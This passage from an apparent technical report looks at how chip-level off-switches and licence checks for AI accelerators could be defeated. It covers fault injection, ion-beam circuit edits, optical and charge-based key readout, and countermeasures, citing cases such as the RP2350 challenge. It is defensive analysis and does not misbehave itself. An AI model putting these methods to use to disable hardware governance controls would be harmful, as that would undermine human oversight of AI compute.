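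The obvious defence is to check each signature before releasing it, but a second fault might skip that check. *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014) examines three versions of the shortcut mathematically. Many attacks work against the unprotected version and an early protected one. A later design resists any one fault, but the proof covers two faults only if the attacker's abilities are more limited.

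In an off-switch, this attack could expose a chip's attestation key or the licensor's signing key. The licensor could even expose its own key by accident. Boneh and colleagues warned that a certificate authority, an organisation that signs digital identity documents, could reveal its key by publishing one signature spoiled by a random computer error. A licensor that signs renewals for a whole fleet would run the same risk if it used the shortcut without checking the results.

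### The RP2350 Hacking Challenge

Chip makers rarely publish how well their defences against faults work. Raspberry Pi, a British company known for cheap computers, is an exception. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) that costs about a dollar.

Raspberry Pi designed the RP2350 to resist fault attacks. It has secure boot and four glitch detectors spread across the silicon. Each detector compares two storage cells that should always agree. If a disturbance upsets one of them, the detector resets the chip. If it upsets both, a deliberate delay in one cell's circuit makes them disagree a clock cycle later. The chip also has a redundancy coprocessor, a circuit that software can use to check that its steps ran in the right order and that duplicate copies of a value still match. If either check fails, the coprocessor halts the processor.

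Raspberry Pi hired outside specialists to test the chip before launch, then offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a 128-bit secret from its antifuse memory. After a month nobody had succeeded, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Its *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries in January 2025, and the company paid $20,000 for each. One entry, by the security company IOActive, came close to reading the antifuses directly with a focused ion beam. The other three used faults. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had commissioned to test the defences, found a fourth fault attack outside the contest.

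Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, attacked the power supply of the RP2350's antifuse memory. The chip reads its security settings from this memory when it starts. To catch power faults, it also reads a known "guard" value close to each important setting, and rejects the setting if the guard value is wrong. But when the memory loses power, it can keep returning the last value it read. Cullen cut the power just after a guard read, so the chip read the guard value in place of its real settings. That value happened to turn on two disabled processor cores and allow debugging, which gave Cullen access to the secret. The chip's glitch detectors did not monitor the supply pin that Cullen used.

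Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham used a voltage glitch to skip an instruction. The chip accepts a restart command over USB, and one type of restart runs software at a chosen address without checking its signature. Only trusted software should be able to request that type. Muench put unsigned software in memory and sent an ordinary restart command, and the glitch made the chip treat it as the restricted type. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that receives the command against faults, but not the function that carries it out, which was written as if its input were safe.

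Muench still had to avoid the detectors. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were calibrated for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, but the USB start-up code runs on a slower clock. Muench described the attack as a multi-month project with many dead ends.

Kévin Courdesses, another independent researcher, ground away part of the package and aimed a home-built laser at the back of the chip. The RP2350 checks software by computing its fingerprint and comparing that with the signature. A laser pulse just before the chip computed the fingerprint made it use a different piece of software, one with a valid signature. The check passed, so the chip ran Courdesses's unsigned software.

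Two instructions in the start-up code were supposed to lock part of the antifuse memory. Hextree had to disturb both with electromagnetic pulses from a coil to keep that part readable. Raspberry Pi says the double fault worked "with reasonable reliability". Like the laser, the coil affected only a small area, so it could corrupt the processor without disturbing the detectors.

### How good were the detectors?

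Hextree's commissioned tests found that the detectors caught many voltage glitches at their highest sensitivity but missed enough to make an attack feasible "with some effort". IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) measured how often glitches changed the count in a simple counting program without triggering a detector. The best rate was almost 14% with the detectors effectively off, nearly 7% at the second-highest sensitivity, and about one in 625,000 at the highest.

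Even that last figure would not stop a patient attacker, because IOActive's equipment could make about 30 attempts a second and needed less than six hours on average for an undetected success. However, the test was unusually favourable to the attacker, because the program repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and the researchers had a precise signal to time their glitches. IOActive thinks attacking a real product by the same method might take several months.

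We also can't infer much from a detector's success rate about attacks that avoid it. In *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, mkesenheimer reproduced one of the published attacks and succeeded in 2.5% of attempts.

An attacker can keep trying to glitch the RP2350 because the chip only resets when it detects a glitch. If it instead disabled itself permanently after 100 failed attempts, a success rate of one in 625,000 attempts would give the attacker about a 1 in 6,250 chance of breaking any one chip. The attacker would expect to ruin thousands of chips before succeeding, which would be prohibitively expensive with accelerators. But a manufacturer would have to be very sure that ordinary power disturbances could not set off the detectors, or it would destroy its customers' chips too.

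Raspberry Pi said the challenge had led it to lower its estimates of how well its glitch detectors work, how hard it is to reliably inject several faults when their timing is uncertain, and how expensive and complex laser attacks are. A designer relying on the original estimates would have overrated the chip's protection against all four fault attacks.

### What later chips fixed

A revision called A4 fixed the flaws behind all four fault attacks, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, published in mid-2025. The company rewrote parts of the permanent start-up code and changed the circuitry around the antifuse memory, but did not fix the weakness that IOActive found in the antifuses themselves.

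The revision did not protect chips already in use, and Raspberry Pi had already sold over half a million boards carrying the RP2350. The start-up code is part of the chip's metal wiring, so no download can replace it. Owners of the original version could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by permanently changing some settings, though blocking Hextree's meant giving up firmware updates over USB. They had no defence against Cullen's or Courdesses's attack. An off-switch with a similar flaw might remain breakable on every accelerator sold before the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

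Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350’s security features* (November 2025), published after the A4 revision, warns that the detectors become less effective at slower clock speeds, which makes attacks during start-up more likely to succeed.

### When a second check helps

Requiring an attacker to inject several faults can be a very strong defence. Suppose each fault succeeds 2% of the time, the successes are independent, and the attacker can make one attempt per second:

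| Faults needed | Chance per attempt | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 0.04% | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 35 hours |
| 10 | About 1 in 10¹⁷ | 3 billion years |

This is part of the appeal of spreading thousands of security blocks over an accelerator. But the multiplication is valid only if success with one fault makes success with the next no more likely. In general, the chance that faults *A* and *B* both succeed is

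P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Suppose the first fault still succeeds 2% of the time, but each later fault then succeeds 50% of the time because the same disturbance tends to affect all the checks. Two faults now take 100 seconds on average. Ten take about seven hours instead of 3 billion years.

A single voltage dip can defeat two checks if it lasts long enough to cover both comparisons or reaches two circuits that share a power supply. If a programmer protects a check by copying it, a disturbance that defeats one copy will probably defeat the other. Cullen's attack exploited a similar dependence. The guard value and the settings came from the same memory, so one loss of power affected both.

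An attacker may also be able to work on the faults one at a time. If each of two glitches has 10,000 possible settings, there are 100 million combinations. But if a side channel shows when the first glitch has worked, the attacker can find its settings before starting on the second, and needs to try at most 20,000 settings in total.

Random delays are meant to prevent this by changing the timing on every run. The RP2350's redundancy coprocessor can add them, but Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal them. Raspberry Pi now advises customers to leave the feature off because it can make an attack easier.

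Repeated checks did make one attack on another microcontroller, the ESP32, impractical. In response to a series of fault attacks, its Chinese manufacturer, Espressif, released a hardened version in 2020 whose start-up code reads important settings several times. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) recount in *Breaking Espressif’s ESP32 V3* that researchers at the security company Ledger tried to corrupt several of those reads with multiple electromagnetic pulses and found it infeasible.

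Delvaux and colleagues looked for a place where one fault would be enough. Shortly before the chip checks its software's signature, it calculates a checksum, a short number used to detect accidental errors. They altered the stored data so that this number matched the address of a useful part of the chip's own start-up code. A single pulse then made the processor jump to that address. This bypassed both secure boot and the encryption of the stored software without changing the settings that the repeated reads protected. Once they had found pulse settings that worked, anyone with the same commercial equipment could repeat the attack in minutes.

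### Automated search

Much of the work in a fault attack is finding a disturbance that has the right effect. An attacker using a voltage glitch has to choose its depth, length and timing. Most combinations do nothing or crash the chip, and only a tiny fraction may be useful.

Software can now do much of this searching. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), published in September by researchers at the test-equipment company Keysight, describes a system that chooses each voltage glitch based on earlier results. Older methods often record only whether a glitch succeeded. GlitchLab also distinguishes between a normal run, a crash, the wrong kind of error and a missing timing signal, so it can learn from failed attempts before it has found a useful fault.

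Hossain and colleagues tested two strategies for finding useful faults on three copies of a circuit board made for practising fault attacks. The goals were to corrupt AES encryption, get a wrong password accepted, and make a program leave a loop early. Both strategies found a useful fault in every trial. On the encryption and loop tasks, they needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than two established search methods. On the password task, the established methods found no useful fault in 5,000 attempts.

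After the first success, one strategy was 7 to 21 times better at reproducing the fault, while the other found 30% more of the settings that could disrupt the encryption. An attacker would usually prefer a fault that is easy to repeat, but a manufacturer testing a chip needs to know every setting its defences should cover.

GlitchLab would have automated only part of Muench's work. It assumes that the attacker has already found a way to disturb the chip's power supply and knows what a successful result looks like. Someone still has to study the chip and work out which error would defeat its security. Automation reduces the laboratory time that follows, so a low success rate protects the chip less than it used to.

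None of these tests involved a data-centre accelerator. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that electromagnetic pulses can corrupt data on two of NVIDIA's current embedded modules, which are small computers for robots and similar machines. An accelerator's main power supply would be much harder to glitch than a microcontroller's, because it delivers about 700 amperes (700 watts at around one volt) and the board has large banks of capacitors to keep the voltage steady. But the circuit that checks a licence needs only a tiny fraction of that power, and if it has its own supply, an attacker could glitch that one instead.

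## What can be read or changed once the package is open?

Most of the attacks described so far leave the package closed, or open it only to let in a laser. Someone who opens a chip can also photograph its circuits, probe its wires, watch its transistors switch and change its wiring. Chip makers routinely do all of this to find faults in their own products, so commercial and university laboratories own the instruments, and many rent them out by the hour.

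Some of the methods destroy the chip. This may not matter to a thief who wants a secret that other chips also hold, but it matters a great deal to an owner who wants to run an accelerator without a licence, because the altered chip must still work.

| Method | What it reads or changes | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging layer by layer | Reads the circuit layout and the contents of read-only memory | No |
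| Microprobing | Reads or drives the voltage on single wires | Often |
| Optical probing through the back | Reads switching activity and bits held in working memory | Yes |
| Electron or ion imaging of charge | Reads flash memory and antifuses | No |
| Editing with a focused ion beam | Cuts and joins wires | Yes, if the edit works |

### Decapping

Decapping is the removal of a chip's package. Engineers decap a smartcard or microcontroller by dissolving the plastic in acid or grinding it away, and a careful laboratory can keep the chip working. To reach the back of the silicon, they may also have to mount the chip upside down on a new circuit board.

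A flip-chip accelerator needs much less work. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* that removing the cooler and any metal lid is enough to expose the back of the silicon. Manufacturers adopted flip-chip packaging partly to cool the chip faster and partly to make their own fault-finding easier.

An accelerator that draws 700 watts cannot run at full load for long without its cooler, but reading a key or watching a licence check requires only a small part of the chip to be active.

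### Reverse engineering

A reverse engineer strips the die one layer at a time and photographs each layer, using an electron microscope where the wires are too fine for an optical one. Software stitches the pictures together and traces the connections between transistors. The process produces a circuit diagram but destroys the chip. Firms such as TechInsights and Texplained do this commercially.

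Recovering a chip's circuit also recovers any data that the factory built into the wiring. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reports that video-game enthusiasts read old read-only memories this way to preserve the games. An attacker would gain nothing from reading an off-switch's public keys, but the circuit diagram also shows where the chip checks its licence, which the attacker needs to know before changing anything.

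An attacker needs to trace only the circuits that enforce the licence, not all 80 billion transistors of an H100. Finding those circuits may be harder than tracing them. Memory is easy to spot in a photograph because of its regular pattern, but a cryptographic circuit made of ordinary logic sits among millions of similar gates, as Zonenberg and colleagues observe. Spreading thousands of security blocks over a die might make them easier to find, because software can search for a repeated pattern. A designer could counter that by laying out each copy differently.

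### Microprobing

In microprobing, an attacker reads signals directly from a wire. The simplest wires to probe are outside the die. Some packages hold a separate memory chip next to the processor, connected to it by bond wires, and an attacker can put needles on those wires and record everything the processor loads.

Wires inside the die are too thin to probe with a needle and lie under other wires. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) describes how an attacker can use a focused ion beam to dig down to the target wire, deposit a metal contact on it, and probe the contact while the chip runs. The chip keeps working if the digging does not cut or short-circuit anything it depends on. An attacker could also use the contact to force the wire's signal to a chosen value.

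Each contact takes time and risks damaging the chip, so microprobing suits an attacker who knows which few wires to probe. If a 256-bit key crosses the chip on eight wires, one byte at a time, the attacker can record it with eight probes at once, or with one probe moved to a different wire for each of eight repetitions. A key that never leaves a small block of logic is much harder to read this way.

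Laboratories can probe much smaller structures if they are willing to damage the chip. In nanoprobing, they remove the upper layers and touch individual transistors with extremely fine needles. Thermo Fisher Scientific claims in *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* that the technique raises the success rate of fault analysis from under 5% to over 90% on the most advanced chips. The company sells the equipment, so it has a reason to overstate the benefit, but needles can evidently reach even very small transistors.

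### Optical probing

An infrared microscope at the back of the chip can look at the transistors without touching them. Engineers use several methods:

- In photon emission analysis, a sensitive camera records the faint infrared light that transistors give off as they switch. It shows which parts of the chip are active and, with a fast enough detector, when.
- In electro-optical probing, a laser beam reflects off a transistor. The voltage there slightly changes the reflection, so the reflected light carries a recording of the signal.
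- In thermal laser stimulation, a laser warms a memory cell one spot at a time. The heat generates a tiny voltage, which raises the current the memory draws. The positions of the sensitive spots differ between a stored 0 and a stored 1.
- In laser logic state imaging, the operator makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency. Transistors that are switched on pass the ripple to the reflected light and those that are off do not, so a single scan shows the state of a whole memory.

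The chip keeps working afterwards. The last two methods need the data to stay unchanged during the scan, so the attacker may have to stop the chip's clock. They capture everything in the scanned area at once, including all the random pieces that masking splits a key into.

Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, tested how cheaply an attacker could use this technique to read a key from a chip. Professional microscopes for the job cost $500,000 to $1 million, but the researchers modified a commercial laser fault-injection station instead, at a total hardware cost of about $100,000. Their main target was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer can configure. It was made on a 20-nanometre process and holds a 256-bit key in battery-powered memory. Its flip-chip package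 left the silicon exposed, so they didn't have to remove anything. Scanning the key memory took about seven minutes, and they could read the key from the resulting picture because they already knew from earlier work which spot corresponded to which bit.

The attack depended on unusually large memory cells. Each measured about 3 micrometres across, roughly ten times what the researchers would have expected on a 20-nanometre chip, probably because the designers wanted to save battery power. Light cannot distinguish details much smaller than

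*R* ≈ λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. In air NA is always below 1. With a wavelength of about 1 micrometre, *R* is at best around 500 nanometres, as University of Florida's *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle* (2021) calculates. A solid immersion lens, which sits directly against the silicon so that the light does not cross an air gap, brings the figure down to about 200 nanometres.

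Memory on the newest processes is far denser. Wccftech's *Intel 18A Process Node* gives 0.021 square micrometres for the smallest memory cell on 18A, Intel's latest manufacturing process. About 400 such cells would fit into one of the cells that store the FPGA's key. A spot 200 nanometres wide would cover one and a half of them, so an attacker would see neighbouring bits blurred together. But a designer who stores a key in large, low-leakage cells, as the FPGA's maker did, loses that protection even on the most advanced chip.

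### Finding a key without a circuit map

Manufacturers have often relied on complexity to protect secrets. Even if an attacker can read every bit in a memory with a microscope, they still have to work out where the key is and how to interpret the image. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to do this in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*.

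The method requires a training chip of the same model as the target, on which the attacker can set the key. The attacker loads a random key and takes a laser image, many times over, and a neural network learns to predict each key bit from the images. The network finds the relevant spots by itself, because only those spots change with the key. Once trained, it should be able to read an unknown key from an image of another chip with the same layout.

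Krachenfels and colleagues tried this on three chips:

| Target | Process | Imaging time | Estimated rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered key memory of an FPGA | 20 nm | 50 images, under 2 hours | $509 |
| Microcontroller memory, otherwise blank | 180 nm | 100 images, about 22 hours | About $6,500 |
| The same memory, otherwise full of random data | 180 nm | 800 images, about 173 hours | $52,000 |
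| Registers of a second FPGA | 60 nm | 50 images, a little over 2 hours | $667 |

The costs cover only the imaging, at $300 an hour for a microscope with an operator. On the first FPGA, 150 images were enough to find the approximate position of all 256 key bits. The imaging took five hours, and finding the positions took under five hours of computing. The researchers estimated another two hours to train a separate network for every bit. The random data in the microcontroller made the task much slower and less reliable, but still possible.

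The researchers tested the networks on held-out images of the training chip and did not read an unknown key from a second chip. They expected differences between chips to matter less than the noise they had already dealt with, which is plausible but untested. All the memory cells were also larger than the laser spot. The researchers suggested that a network might distinguish smaller cells that blur together, since it needs only some difference between the images for 0 and for 1, but they had not tried this.

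An attacker who cannot set the key has nothing to train on, which protects a key that the factory writes permanently into fuses, at least while it stays there. However, many chips use a permanent key to unlock other keys that the owner can change, and these other keys sit unencrypted in registers when the chip uses them. An accelerator's attestation key would often be one of the protected keys, because the owner does not need to be able to choose it.

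### Reading stored charge

An electron microscope can show the trapped charge that stores data in flash memory and the related EEPROM. In August 2026, Skorobogatov and Vertal used this method to read a chip that no longer worked at all (*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*).

The chip came from the airbag controller of a crashed Mercedes-Benz van. An electrical surge had burned holes in its package, melted some of its wires and vaporised part of the silicon. Skorobogatov and Vertal practised on blank chips of the same type and learned from them how the memory was arranged. They then removed the silicon from the back of the damaged chip and imaged the charge in its memory cells. They checked the data against the memory's error-correction bits, six for every 32 bits of data, and found no errors. They then copied the data to a working controller and read from it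 that the van had braked from 54 to 19 kilometres per hour before the collision.

Their chip was in some ways easier to attack than a modern accelerator, because it had only 16 kilobytes of memory and was made on a 130-nanometre process. The equipment costs several hundred thousand euros. The preparation destroys the chip, though that loss mattered little in this case. Advanced processors generally have no flash on the die, so an off-switch is more exposed to this method if it keeps a secret in a separate flash chip. The secret would remain there even if someone cut the power or wrecked the electronics.

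### The antifuse study

Antifuses seemed much safer. Programming one breaks down an insulator about a nanometre thick, and the damage is too small for an ordinary electron microscope to see. A vendor had described the contents as "virtually impossible to detect", and Skorobogatov had earlier rated antifuse security as extremely high. Zonenberg and colleagues at IOActive knew of at least one well-known security-testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash and ordinary fuses but not antifuses.

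The claims rested on the cost of examining one bit at a time. A transmission electron microscope can show the broken insulator, but only in a thin slice cut from the chip. Each slice takes about a day and several thousand dollars, so reading a 256-bit key could cost more than half a million dollars. A trade-press article in 2000 assumed that each slice would use up a whole chip, so that reading 800,000 antifuses would require 800,000 chips. Zonenberg and colleagues put the number at a few dozen chips at most, but even that would deter most attackers.

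They avoided slicing by looking for the electrical effect of the damage. A focused ion beam knocks electrons out of whatever it strikes, and a detector collects them to form an image. The beam also leaves positive charge behind. Where that charge can't drain away, it builds up and pulls the escaping electrons back, so the spot looks dark. Spots where it can drain away look bright. Engineers call this passive voltage contrast, and chip makers have long used it to find broken connections.

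In the RP2350, the microcontroller from Raspberry Pi's hacking contest, a metal contact leads to each pair of antifuse cells. When an antifuse has broken down, a transistor in its cell conducts and drains charge from the contact, which then appears bright. The contact stays dark if the antifuse is intact, because the transistor does not conduct. An electron beam would not have worked, because its negative charge switches the transistors off.

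The RP2350 has 24 blocks of 4,096 antifuses, made on a 40-nanometre process. To learn which physical cell matched which address, Zonenberg and colleagues wrote test patterns into two blank chips, and they had the map after about three days. After the initial preparation, they imaged one complete block in about an hour. The bright and dark contacts were distinct enough for software to read. An attacker who has the map needs one target chip, a day to prepare it and a few hours of beam time.

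The attack reads two neighbouring rows together, because two cells share each contact:

| Bit in row A | Bit in row B | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Dark |
| 0 | 1 | Bright |
| 1 | 0 | Bright |
| 1 | 1 | Bright |

If row A contains a key and row B is blank, the attacker can read the whole key. The researchers think this layout would be common, because the chip sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time, which encourages designers to put only one key on each page. If row B contains random data, a dark contact still means the key bit is 0, but a bright one means it could be either 0 or 1. The attacker would then learn roughly 32 bits of a 128-bit key with certainty, and the rest would be too many to guess.

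Zonenberg and colleagues suggest a mitigation that uses the shared contact. For every key bit in row A, the designer writes the opposite bit in row B. Each pair then contains exactly one 1, so every contact looks bright whatever the key is. This doubles the memory needed, but it works on existing chips if row B is still free. They expect that someone will eventually defeat it by reading the rows separately, for example by keeping one switched off during the scan, but they had not managed that when they published.

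A focused ion beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the University of Washington rents one to businesses for $200 an hour, plus $165 for staff assistance. A few hours would cost between one and two thousand dollars. The researchers argue that the same physics applies to many antifuse designs, though they tested only one. The result removes the reason for assuming that nobody can read an accelerator's antifuses at this price, but it does not establish that anyone can, because accelerators use much finer processes and their antifuses may be arranged differently.

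### What a destroyed chip is worth

If an off-switch checked licences with a secret shared by the whole product line, an attacker could sacrifice one chip and forge licences for all the others. This class break would cost very little compared with the price of the hardware. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend giving each device its own key, or using public-key cryptography so that the device need not hold a valuable long-term secret.

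Destructive reading gains the attacker much less when each chip has a different key, because a forged licence for a dead chip is useless. The dead chip's attestation key could still let another computer impersonate it, for instance to convince an inspector's server that a missing accelerator was in its rack. But an owner couldn't use this method to smuggle out working accelerators, because copying each one's key would destroy it.

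Optical probing removes that protection, because it leaves the owner with both the key and a working chip. The owner could move the accelerator abroad and leave behind an ordinary computer that uses the key to impersonate it. To prevent this, it is safer to keep the key in antifuses that only a destructive method can read than in a register under transparent silicon. In practice, the key is likely to be in both places at some point.

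An attacker who destroys one accelerator to trace its licence-checking circuit also learns where that circuit is on every other accelerator of the same design, but still has to change each one.

### Editing a chip that has to keep working

A focused ion beam can rewire a chip as well as photograph it. The beam fires heavy ions, usually gallium, which knock atoms out of the surface and can cut through a wire. With a suitable gas added, the beam can also deposit metal or insulator to make new connections. An attacker might use it to disconnect the circuit that stops the processor, or to fix the result of the licence check permanently at "valid". The processor would then run without a valid licence, so the attacker would not need to extract a key or forge a signature.

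Chip makers routinely edit prototypes. New designs often contain mistakes, and making a corrected batch of an advanced chip can take six to eight weeks and cost $5 million to $10 million. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) says an edit can test the correction in hours, for hundreds or thousands of dollars. The company can repeat a successful edit on hundreds of chips so that customers and software teams can start work. *Cybersecurity* (2022) says a single job can take from hours to several days, and warns that an experienced adversary could use the same process.

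An attacker has some disadvantages compared with the manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers steer the beam using the original design files, which show every buried wire. An attacker has to steal those files or reconstruct the relevant part by destroying other chips to study them. Editing also takes a lot of skill, because the operator must recognise when the beam reaches the right layer. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) says that even experts do not have a 100% success rate. A manufacturer that ruins a prototype can try another at little cost, but an attacker loses an expensive working accelerator with each failed edit.

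### Does a 7-nanometre process defeat the beam?

Some proposals for off-switches rely on accelerators having features too small to edit. Petrie (2025) says in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that features on advanced processes, such as those below 7 nanometres, are smaller than the resolution of most common editing tools, for example gallium beams. Petrie cites *Patterning in an Imperfect World* by Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues (2016), a paper on the limits of ion beams at the 14-nanometre generation.

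Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The name of a manufacturing process no longer gives the size of anything on the chip. Intel's 18A is named after 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres, but Wccftech reports that its finest wires repeat every 32 nanometres and its transistor gates every 50. Thermo Fisher Scientific lists an image resolution of 3.5 nanometres for its gallium editing system and 2.5 nanometres for a newer model. Either system could distinguish wires that far apart.

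Cutting a wire without damaging its neighbours is harder than seeing it, though, and Petrie has a point here. In 2020, the smallest hole that EAG Laboratories could make was 100 nanometres across, wide enough to span three of 18A's finest wires. Such a hole could be at most 2 micrometres deep, or 20 times its width. Engineers can get closer to the wire by opening a wider area first, if the design leaves room.

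Over roughly 20 years, the smallest features on a chip shrank about 36-fold, from 500 to 14 nanometres, while gallium beams improved only about 6-fold, according to Intel engineers Livengood and Tan (2014) in *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*. They said this had steadily reduced the range of edits that engineers could complete.

A smaller beam does not solve the whole problem. The operator watches an image while the beam digs, and has to stop on the right layer before destroying it. Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, calculated how this changes when every dimension shrinks to a fraction α of its previous size. Each pixel of the image still needs the same number of ions, but covers only α² of the old area, so the beam digs 1/α² times deeper while forming it. The layer is also thinner by α. Together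 these make the task harder by

1/α³ = 1/0.7³ ≈ 2.9

for the typical α of 0.7. Greenzweig and colleagues, also at Intel, judged that after several generations of this the task was at the limit of what was feasible.

EAG Laboratories says it has edited chips "at the 7nm scale" for customers developing new products. It also says it can work on any process if it finds a spot with enough clearance. EAG was advertising a service, and its customers could supply their design files, but the edits it described are two generations beyond the one in Petrie's reference.

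Lighter ions and better sources can make finer beams than gallium:

| Ion | Reported beam performance | Drawback or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Image resolution of 3.5 nm | Smallest hole about 100 nm in 2020 |
| Neon | Beam 1–2 nm wide | Less established for editing than gallium |
| Helium | Image resolution below 0.5 nm; has shaped structures under 10 nm | Removes material slowly and tends to lodge in silicon |
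| Caesium | Beam under 1 nm wide | A projection from early measurements |

The helium performance comes from Livengood and Tan. *Helium Ion Microscopy. Extending the frontiers of nanotechnology* gives the neon figure and helium's drawbacks. Steele, Knuffman and McClelland (2014) made the caesium projection in *New Ion Source for High Precision FIB Nanomachining and Circuit Edit*. Petrie's phrase "most common" tools does not rule out these instruments, and a company able to buy thousands of accelerators would not be limited to common tools.

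What an attacker can reach also depends on which side of the chip they work from. An older account, *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, already called it virtually impossible to reach transistor signals from the front of a chip with ten or more metal layers. Toolmakers responded by building instruments that work from the back, using an infrared microscope to see through the silicon. EAG Laboratories says the back is often the best way into a flip-chip.

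A signal can be vulnerable anywhere along its route, including where it passes through a wider wire or a less crowded area, so the attacker doesn't have to cut the smallest wire. Petrie proposes placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control, which keeps the route short and means any slip by the attacker could damage useful circuits. That seems a better defence than small features alone.

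An attacker would also have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design, which would take an enormous number of edits unless cutting one shared wire could disable many blocks. If each edit succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the chip, a hundred edits all succeed 37% of the time, and a thousand all succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. An off-switch with a single enforcement point lacks this protection, and its designer should assume that a skilled laboratory can edit it.

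### Power wiring on the back

The back of the silicon may not stay exposed. On most chips, the wires that deliver power run through the same layers as those that carry signals. Some new processes move the power wiring to the other side of the transistors, which saves energy and leaves more space for signals. This puts the transistors between two sets of metal wiring, and infrared light cannot pass through metal. Intel (2026) describes its 18A process, which works this way, as production-ready.

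*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, presented in October 2026, says that laser-voltage probing and photon emission "will no longer work" on such chips. Laser fault injection from the back should also work less well, because it depends on the same transparent silicon. An ion beam can cut through the metal, but that metal would be delivering power to the circuits the attacker wants to keep running.

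Chip makers lose the same access to their own products. They cannot sell a chip they cannot debug, so they are developing replacements. One is electron-beam probing, which reads signals from the front of the chip but needs a clear line of sight. Engineers have to cut holes with an ion beam to create one, and more than ten layers of wiring leave few good places to cut. The October 2026 work uses simulations and test data from the chip's designers to choose where to cut, and an attacker would not normally have that information.

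X-rays can pass through layers that stop infrared light. Researchers at NVIDIA and the microscope company Sigray have used a scanning X-ray microscope to alter the behaviour of transistors in flip-chip packages, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices*. They want to use this method to locate faults in chips with power wiring on the back. A beam that can disturb a chosen transistor through metal could also, in principle, inject a fault into a security check.

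Intel reported in November 2025 that it had a working method for locating faults in chips with this kind of wiring. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) combines new probes, new ways of preparing the chip and better electrical diagnosis. Attackers will probably have to wait for such methods to reach laboratories that rent out their equipment, as the optical microscopes did. Meanwhile, the H100s already in data centres have bare silicon under their coolers.

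## What defences are built into the chip itself?

Chip designers have defences against most of these attacks. They developed many of these defences for bank and pay-television cards. Each defence makes a particular kind of attack harder, and some require so much space or power that designers use them only around the most sensitive circuits.

### Metal shields

A shield makes it harder to reach a chip's wires from the front with needles or a focused ion beam. In 1995, for example, the chip maker STM ran a sensor line in zigzags across the top metal layer of a smartcard chip, according to *Tamper Resistance*. If someone broke or short-circuited the line, the chip detected the damage at the next power-up and overwrote its keys.

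A solid metal plate would give much less protection, because an attacker could drill through it. *SALSy* (2023) argues that a shield is valid only if drilling through it makes the chip fail.

Active shields carry a changing signal because an attacker can imitate a steady voltage on a sensor line by holding the line at that voltage with a needle. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical design, in which a generator sends an unpredictable pattern through the shield and a comparator checks it against a copy that travelled through lower layers. A mismatch triggers an alarm. Attackers with a focused ion beam can reroute the signal around the area they want to open, or disable the comparator.

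The beam may also fit between the shield's wires. If an instrument can dig holes 20 times as deep as they are wide, reaching a target 4 micrometres below the shield takes a hole only 4/20 = 0.2 micrometres wide. That hole can pass through any larger gap without touching the shield. Designers can counter this by putting shield wires in lower layers, where the wires are finer and closer to the target. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* describes a method called iPROBE that chooses where to put these wires, and leaves less area exposed than traditional shields do, with less overhead.

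An active shield typically takes up a whole layer of wiring, and its pattern generator uses extra space and power. Rahman and colleagues judge that almost all defences against probing take up too much area and reduce performance too much for most high-end chips. On an accelerator, a full shield would also take space from the thick upper wires that deliver about 700 amperes. A shield over the security circuits alone would be more practical.

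Erasing keys does not protect an off-switch that uses only a public key to check licences. The shield's alarm would have to stop the processor instead, and an attacker could try to cut the wire that carries the alarm.

### Sensors and the gaps between them

Fault attacks can work without damaging any wiring, so designers add sensors for voltage, clock speed, temperature and light. Some smartcards reset if their clock runs too slowly, because attackers used to slow chips down to observe them. But cheap card readers sometimes had erratic clocks at power-up, which caused false alarms. Designers eventually gave smartcards internal clocks.

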